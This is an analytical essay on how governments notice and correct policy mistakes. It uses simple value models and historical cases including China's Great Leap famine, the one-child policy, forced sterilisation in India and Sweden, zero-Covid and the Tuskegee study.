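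Stopping a wrong policy early doesn't help if the harm is irreversible. Suppose a wrong policy does damage every year to the end of the horizon, as a dam might if it destroyed a fishery. At *p* = 0.7, the fast system is then worth 2.9 and the slow one 2.4. The slow system has lost its advantage, and its six-year delay is wasted unless reviewers use the time to look for mistakes. If they reject half of the wrong policies before they start, and none of the good ones, the slow system is worth 9.6. A long environmental review is therefore valuable only if it sometimes changes a decision.

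Governments can often learn whether a policy works with less harm by piloting it first. Suppose the fast system tries a policy on a tenth of the country for two years and extends it only if it works. At *p* = 0.7 this is worth about 18.9, more than any system in the table, because a wrong policy loses only 0.4 before the government abandons it. The calculation assumes that officials report honestly. If they report half of the failed pilots as successes, and the government extends those policies and takes 20 years to stop them, the value drops to about 12.9, below the slow system's 14.4. Chinese officials who hope for promotion have a reason to misreport failures in this way. Some projects are also hard to pilot because, like a tunnel, they are useless until finished, but a country can build one railway line and count the passengers before approving the next.

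An urgent threat favours speed. Suppose the right policy is worth 4 a year for the first six years, as a vaccine might be in an epidemic, and 1 a year afterwards. At *p* = 0.7 the fast system is now worth 18.8, while the slow one is still worth 14.4 because it starts after the emergency is over. But people in a hurry know less, so *p* may be lower just when delay does the most harm.

Democracies usually deal with this by suspending some vetoes for a limited time. In June 2023 a burning tanker lorry brought down part of the I-95 motorway in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania's elected governor, Josh Shapiro, declared an emergency, which let him set aside the normal rules on permits and contracts, and traffic was moving again after 12 days. Such a declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, under a constitutional amendment that the state's voters approved in 2021.

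## How large policy mistakes are found and stopped

Acting quickly is less dangerous when a government can soon stop a policy that turns out to be a mistake. This depends on who discovers the mistake, whether they dare to report it, and what the people in charge stand to lose by continuing it. The philosopher Karl Popper based his case for democracy on the ability to remove bad rulers before they do too much harm.

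### Popper's question

Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, asks how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He complains that philosophers from Plato to Marx kept asking who should rule and changed only the answer, which for Plato was the best people. In a democracy, a majority can simply vote the government out. Writing in *Der Spiegel* (1987), Popper had sorted all states into two kinds by whether their citizens can remove the government peacefully.

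Popper admits that majorities can be wrong even about the most important matters, and that voters often misjudge a government's record. But people who have lived under a government for several years have some basis for judging it, whereas philosophers have never found a reliable way to pick the best ruler in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces his politics to his view that scientists make progress by testing theories and discarding the ones that fail. He wanted governments to treat their policies similarly.

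Popper's argument is a better reply to Plato than praising the wisdom of voters, because it still works if voters are foolish. But he goes too far when he calls the evil of dictatorship certain, since most Singaporeans did well under Lee Kuan Yew. Elections also remove governments rather than policies. Voters judge hundreds of decisions with one vote, and the next government may keep the bad ones. Popper preferred two-party systems because a coalition can lose votes and stay in office, so nobody takes the blame. But both of Spain's main parties kept promising railways that would never repay their cost, so voters who objected had no large party to vote for.

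### Four steps to a correction

Before a government can correct a mistake, someone has to notice it and be able to say so. People in power then have to hear about it and have a reason to act.

| Step | On a failing railway | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Engineers find that a tunnel will cost three times the estimate | Poor measurement, or harm that takes decades to appear |
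| They can say so | The engineers put the figure in their report | Fear of prison or a ruined career |
| Those in power hear it | The report reaches ministers unaltered | Officials who intercept or soften bad news |
| Those in power have reason to act | Ministers expect to lose more by continuing than by stopping | Secure rulers, or victims whose support nobody needs |

One weak step can keep a bad policy going for years. Suppose that each year each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, provided the ones before it have. The chance of a correction that year is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, and an average mistake lasts about a year and a half. If fear cuts the chance that anyone speaks up to 10 per cent, the yearly chance of a correction drops to 7 per cent and an average mistake lasts almost 14 years. Even perfect measurement would then raise the yearly chance only to 8 per cent.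 In reality the steps also affect one another. People stop reporting problems when nobody responds, and they stop much sooner when rulers punish them for it.

### Why rulers hear too little

Yang considers a lack of reliable information one of the two basic problems of autocracy, along with the inability to make credible promises. Rulers can learn what is going wrong from a free press, independent associations and contested elections, but they lose that knowledge if they suppress them. Local officials still know about the problems but may not want to report them. Under Mao, a private remark to a relative could lead to persecution, and officials exaggerated good news to prove their loyalty. Even without terror, officials who hope for promotion have a reason to hide a bad year.

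China's later leaders found partial substitutes. Citizens can petition higher authorities through "letters and visits" offices, and many villages have elected their own heads. Yang writes that the leadership has tolerated thousands of street protests a year and much online criticism because these reveal grievances and corrupt officials before anger spreads. He cites a field experiment by Buntaine and colleagues (2024) in which complaining about factories publicly on social media cut pollution considerably more than complaining privately to the regulator.

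Instruments can sometimes replace officials' reports. When China's central government installed air-quality monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing, reported particle pollution immediately rose by about 35 per cent (Greenstone et al., 2022), presumably because local officials could no longer edit the figures. Some officials in Xi'an tampered with the monitors by stuffing cotton yarn into them, and a court jailed them in 2017.

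These substitutes work best on problems the leadership already wants to solve. The leadership rarely tolerates large protests or criticism of the central government, and it never allows open elections at county level or above. It also denies promotion to officials who let protests grow beyond a certain size, so a mayor has as much reason to detain petitioners as to fix what they complain about. Surveillance technology can hide discontent from leaders. Yang cites research finding that unrest fell after police forces bought facial-recognition systems, but people who stay at home because of the cameras may be just as angry.

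### Trials set up to succeed

Few countries have piloted policies as systematically as China. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Shaoda Wang and David Yang (2021) traced 633 trials that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. The trials lasted a little over two years on average. About 54 per cent of the policies became national policy and ministries quietly dropped the rest, so the trials screened out many ideas.

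But the trials also made policies look better than they were. In 80.7 per cent of them, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out, even though the national planning commission asks for representative sites. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politics, with ambitious local leaders keener to take part and ministers favouring places where they had connections. Local governments also spent almost 5 per cent more than usual on the policy area under trial, and didn't repeat the extra spending when the policy went national.

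Suppose a policy raises incomes by 3 per cent in rich counties and lowers them by 1 per cent in poor ones, and a quarter of counties are rich. A trial held only in rich counties would show a gain of 3 per cent, but the average effect across all counties would be zero.

A careful ministry could allow for this. To find out whether ministries did, Wang and Yang looked at test sites that happened to receive a windfall from land sales during a trial. The money couldn't have improved the policy itself, yet ministries were more likely to extend policies whose test sites had received a windfall. After a policy went national, the places that most resembled the test sites gained the most from it.

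Since 2013, fewer policy ideas have come from local governments in China. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, used 3.7 million official documents to trace 115,679 policies between 2004 and 2020. Over that period, 82 per cent of the policies local governments carried out began locally, and officials who devised new ones tended to win promotion. After 2013, promotion went to those who most actively carried out central policies, and the share of top-down policies rose by 40 per cent. Luo and colleagues found that industrial policies from the centre suited local conditions less well and did less for output, patents and exports. Centralisation did help spread good ideas that officials competing for the same post had been reluctant to copy from each other, but by the researchers' rough calculation this didn't make up for the poorer fit. Officials who are promoted for carrying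 out orders also have little reason to report that an order is failing.

### The famine of 1959 to 1961

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn a very poor farming country into an industrial power within a few years. The state controlled all grain, banned private stores of it and moved farm workers into industry. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of estimates from 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the famine that followed. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million and doubts the historian Frank Dikötter's figure of 45 million. Any such estimate depends on how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter assumed a normal rate of 10 deaths per 1,000 people a year, which Ó Gráda thinks is implausibly low. In a country of about 650 million, raising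 the assumed rate by one death per 1,000 lowers the estimated toll by 650,000 for each year of the famine.

Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people in China had an average of 2,329 calories a day, nearly three times what they needed to avoid mass death. Many still starved because the state fixed each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a bigger share from more productive regions. For example, the state might expect 100 units of grain from one county and 60 from another of the same size, and set quotas that should leave each with 40. If both harvests come in 15 per cent short, the first county keeps only 25 units and the second keeps 31. If each county needs 30 to survive, only the more fertile one starves. Death rates across China were indeed higher in more productive regions, and Meng and colleagues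 estimate that the rigid quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

Prompt and honest reports could have led Beijing to cut the quotas, and some did arrive at first. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013) reviews a collection of party documents, including a summary of telephone reports from April 1958 that described acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) describes how, in late 1958, Mao condemned the hunger and overwork and recognised that officials were driving peasants too hard for fear of being called rightists. But after the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a meeting at Lushan in July 1959, Mao purged him, revived the Leap and began a new campaign against rightists.

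After that, telling the truth was very dangerous. The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959–60, and it emerged in 1961 that 70 per cent of the labels were wrong. One county party secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to hold back 100 letters, and an official who had written to Mao about mass starvation ended up doing hard labour. In Sichuan, some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints. Officials who had invented bumper harvests now had to deliver the grain, so they tortured subordinates and villagers to find hidden stocks, which often didn't exist. The state took 39.7 per cent of the crop that season.

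It is plausible, but not settled, that ambition made this worse. James Kung and Shuo Chen argued in 2011 that provincial leaders who hoped for a higher party rank seized more grain. But in a 2023 notice, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, editors at the American Political Science Review, which published the study, warned that errors may make its core findings unreliable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung compared officials ranked just above and just below full membership of the party's Central Committee, and still found that career incentives affected how much grain they took.

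Ó Gráda blames Mao for reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance, while Bernstein thinks Mao wilfully disregarded what he already knew. Both can be partly right, because Mao knew enough in early 1959 to change course, and by punishing Peng he made sure he would learn less afterwards. In October 1960 he received a report that 1.05 million people had died in Xinyang prefecture, 14 per cent of its population. The following year the government sent grain from its reserves to the countryside and became a net importer of food, which ended the famine. It had held those reserves throughout the famine and could have released them much earlier.

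The Great Leap Forward produced some useful reservoirs and canals, but very little else to offset the deaths. The same government had done far better in the years before, when, according to Ó Gráda, it ran large immunisation campaigns and almost eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera. Doctors already knew that vaccination worked, so it mattered less that nobody could criticise the campaigns.

### Famine and hunger under elected governments

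Sen argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famines usually threaten only a small part of the population, and even a poor government can prevent one by providing food or paid work. Leaders who expect to face voters and reporters have a strong reason to do so. India's last great famine killed 2 to 3 million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. When drought ruined harvests in the state of Maharashtra thirty years later, the government gave work to as many as 5 million people.

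Newspapers seem to matter as well as votes. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) compared Indian states and found that when food production fell by 10 per cent, a state with average newspaper circulation increased public food distribution by 1 per cent. A state in the top quarter for circulation increased it by more than 2 per cent.

Critics object that Sen's claim depends heavily on what counts as a "substantial" famine. Some later estimates put the extra deaths in the Maharashtra drought at 70,000 or more. Olivier Rubin (2009) points to hunger crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005, where the president denied that there was a famine. Most democracies are also too rich for famine to be likely, and China has avoided famine since the early 1960s without free elections. A more modest version of Sen's claim survives these objections. No elected government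 has presided over a famine close to the scale of China's, though independent India was certainly poor enough to have one.

Sen himself made the comparison most damaging to India. In a 1989 book, he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had about 3.9 million more deaths in an ordinary year than it would have had at China's death rate. By that estimate, India's excess deaths every eight years equalled the toll of China's famine. Few of those deaths made the news. A reporter can photograph a starving village, but the death of a child from diarrhoea after years of poor food looks like a private misfortune. Around 2020, about 35 per cent of Indian children under five were still too short for their age, a common sign of long-term malnutrition. The press and the opposition were free to raise the subject, but governments didn't expect to lose office over it.

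### The one-child policy

In September 1980 China's Communist Party asked its members to have only one child, and local governments soon imposed the limit on most couples. One of the people behind the policy was Song Jian, a missile scientist who projected that the population would pass 4 billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each. But fertility had already dropped from almost six children per woman in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade, during an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families.

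The one-child policy brought some benefits. Parents with one child could spend more on that child, and city girls without brothers often got a better education than their mothers had. The government says that birth control prevented 400 million births, but this figure covers all birth control since the early 1970s, and many demographers think it is far too high because fertility also fell quickly in countries such as Thailand as people became richer and better educated. Daniel Goodkind (2017) defended a similar total, estimating that all of China's birth limits since 1971 had reduced the population by 360 to 520 million by 2015.

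The harm from China's one-child policy fell mainly on women. In 1983 alone doctors sterilised more than 20 million people, many of them under compulsion. Couples who wanted a son aborted girls, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls. Small families have also left fewer workers to support a growing number of pensioners.

Officials soon knew something was wrong with China's one-child policy. Farmers resisted so strongly that in 1984 the leadership began to allow more rural couples a second child. From 1985, Yicheng county in Shanxi province tried a two-child rule, and its population grew more slowly than the country's. Demographers privately appealed to the leadership for reform in 2004 and 2009. The leaders had this information, but few of them had a reason to act on it. Local officials could lose promotion if births exceeded the target, and hundreds of thousands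 of people worked in birth control. Twenty-four provinces collected about 20 billion yuan in fines from parents in 2012.

China did not let all couples have two children until 2016, 31 years after the Yicheng trial began. It raised the limit to three in 2021. By then most couples didn't want more. Annual births fell from nearly 18 million in 2016 to 9 million in 2023.

### Sterilisation in India and Sweden

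India tried similar methods but dropped most of them after one election. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the newspapers, and parliament later postponed the election due in 1976. Her son Sanjay promoted a mass sterilisation campaign. Officials had quotas to fill, and some states withheld pay from teachers who had not brought in enough people. Surgeons sterilised more than 8 million people in the year to March 1977, up from 2.7 million the year before. A commission of inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

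Indira Gandhi called an election in January 1977. Some historians think she expected to win because censorship and flattering intelligence reports had hidden how angry people were. Her party lost every seat in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, including her own. Voters also resented the arrests and slum demolitions, so forced sterilisation was not the only reason she lost. But the new government ended it, and surgeons performed fewer than 1 million sterilisations the following year.

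That correction didn't protect everyone. Later governments shifted sterilization from men to women, many of them poor, and kept using targets and crowded surgical camps. In November 2014 at least 13 women died after a surgeon in Chhattisgarh operated on 83 in a few hours. In 2016 India's Supreme Court ordered an end to the camps.

Sweden sterilised people for four decades without suspending elections. Its parliament passed a sterilisation law in 1934 with broad support, widened it in 1941 and repealed it in 1975. Doctors sterilised about 63,000 people, more than 90 per cent of them women. In the early years the main aim was to stop people with mental illness or learning disabilities, or people officials considered antisocial, from having children. Many agreed only because they couldn't otherwise leave an institution or have an abortion, though in later years many women asked for the operation.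 A government inquiry reported in 2000 that doctors had sterilised about 21,000 people by force, and that officials had pressured another 6,000 into agreeing.

Sweden's sterilisation law was public, and any newspaper could have attacked it. But the main parties and most voters regarded it as a sensible part of the welfare state, so a change of government would not have ended it. Many of the victims also could not vote. Until 1945 Sweden denied the vote to people living on poor relief, and until 1989 to people whom a court had declared legally incompetent. A national debate began only in 1997, when the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about the sterilisations in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter. Two years later parliament offered surviving victims 175,000 kronor each.

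### Zero-Covid

China's response to Covid began with a failure to report. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government had built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections straight to Beijing. When doctors in Wuhan noticed a new kind of pneumonia in December 2019, hospitals instead deferred to local officials, who played it down. Police reprimanded an eye doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. On 20 January 2020 the government confirmed that the virus passed between people, and three days later it sealed off Wuhan.

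The policy that followed worked very well for almost two years. Quarantine, testing and closed borders nearly eliminated the virus by April 2020, and for most of that time life in China was closer to normal than in Europe or America. By early December 2022 the country had reported about 5,200 deaths. At the American death rate, it would have lost about 4.6 million people. The official count is too low, but no plausible correction would bring it close to 4.6 million.

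The Omicron variant then spread too easily for these methods to contain. Hong Kong's outbreak in early 2022 was a clear warning. About 9,000 people died there in three months, most of them old and not fully vaccinated. Shanghai confined most of its 25 million residents to their homes that spring, and many ran short of food. Yet by late November only about 40 per cent of mainland Chinese over 80 had received a booster.

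People could see this but couldn't openly criticise it. In May the party's top committee told officials to fight any speech that questioned the policy. When the head of the World Health Organization called zero-Covid unsustainable, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Xi Jinping had linked the policy closely to his own leadership. Local officials lost their jobs over outbreaks but not over low vaccination rates, so they spent their money on testing.

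On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied, and protests broke out in several large cities. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions on 7 December. The protests may have prompted this, but the virus was already out of control in several cities, and local governments were running out of money. By early February officials had counted about 83,000 deaths in hospitals, while outside estimates of deaths that winter range from about 1 million to almost 2 million.

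Omicron would have killed many people whenever China reopened, but a planned exit could have saved a large number of them. New Zealand had also eliminated the virus. It gave up the goal of elimination in October 2021, had fully vaccinated about 90 per cent of people over 12 by mid-December, and opened its borders the next year. Over the whole pandemic it had few, if any, excess deaths. China probably did better than the United States but worse than New Zealand, largely because of the deaths that followed its sudden exit.

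### Where correction fails, and for whom

Chinese citizens and officials usually noticed the harm early. The news either failed to reach the top, as in 1959, or reached leaders who had no pressing reason to respond, as when the demographers appealed. Monitors and trials can help information reach leaders, but they can't give leaders a reason to act on it. An autocracy with good information will probably correct mistakes that threaten growth or public order, but may leave others uncorrected for decades.

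Elected governments are more likely than unelected ones to hear about their mistakes, but they fail to act when too few voters care. From 1932, the US Public Health Service withheld proper treatment from about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to study how the disease developed. The study continued after penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, and its doctors published their results in medical journals. It lasted through ten presidential elections, and most Black people in Alabama couldn't vote until 1965. After a reporter made the study public in July 1972, the government ended it within four months.

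Prisoners, foreigners, children and patients in institutions are in much the same position today, because politicians can usually win elections without them. They depend on courts and journalists to take up their case, and on voters to care about people unlike themselves. Elections are of even less use against harm that takes thirty years to appear, because the politicians who caused it have retired by then.
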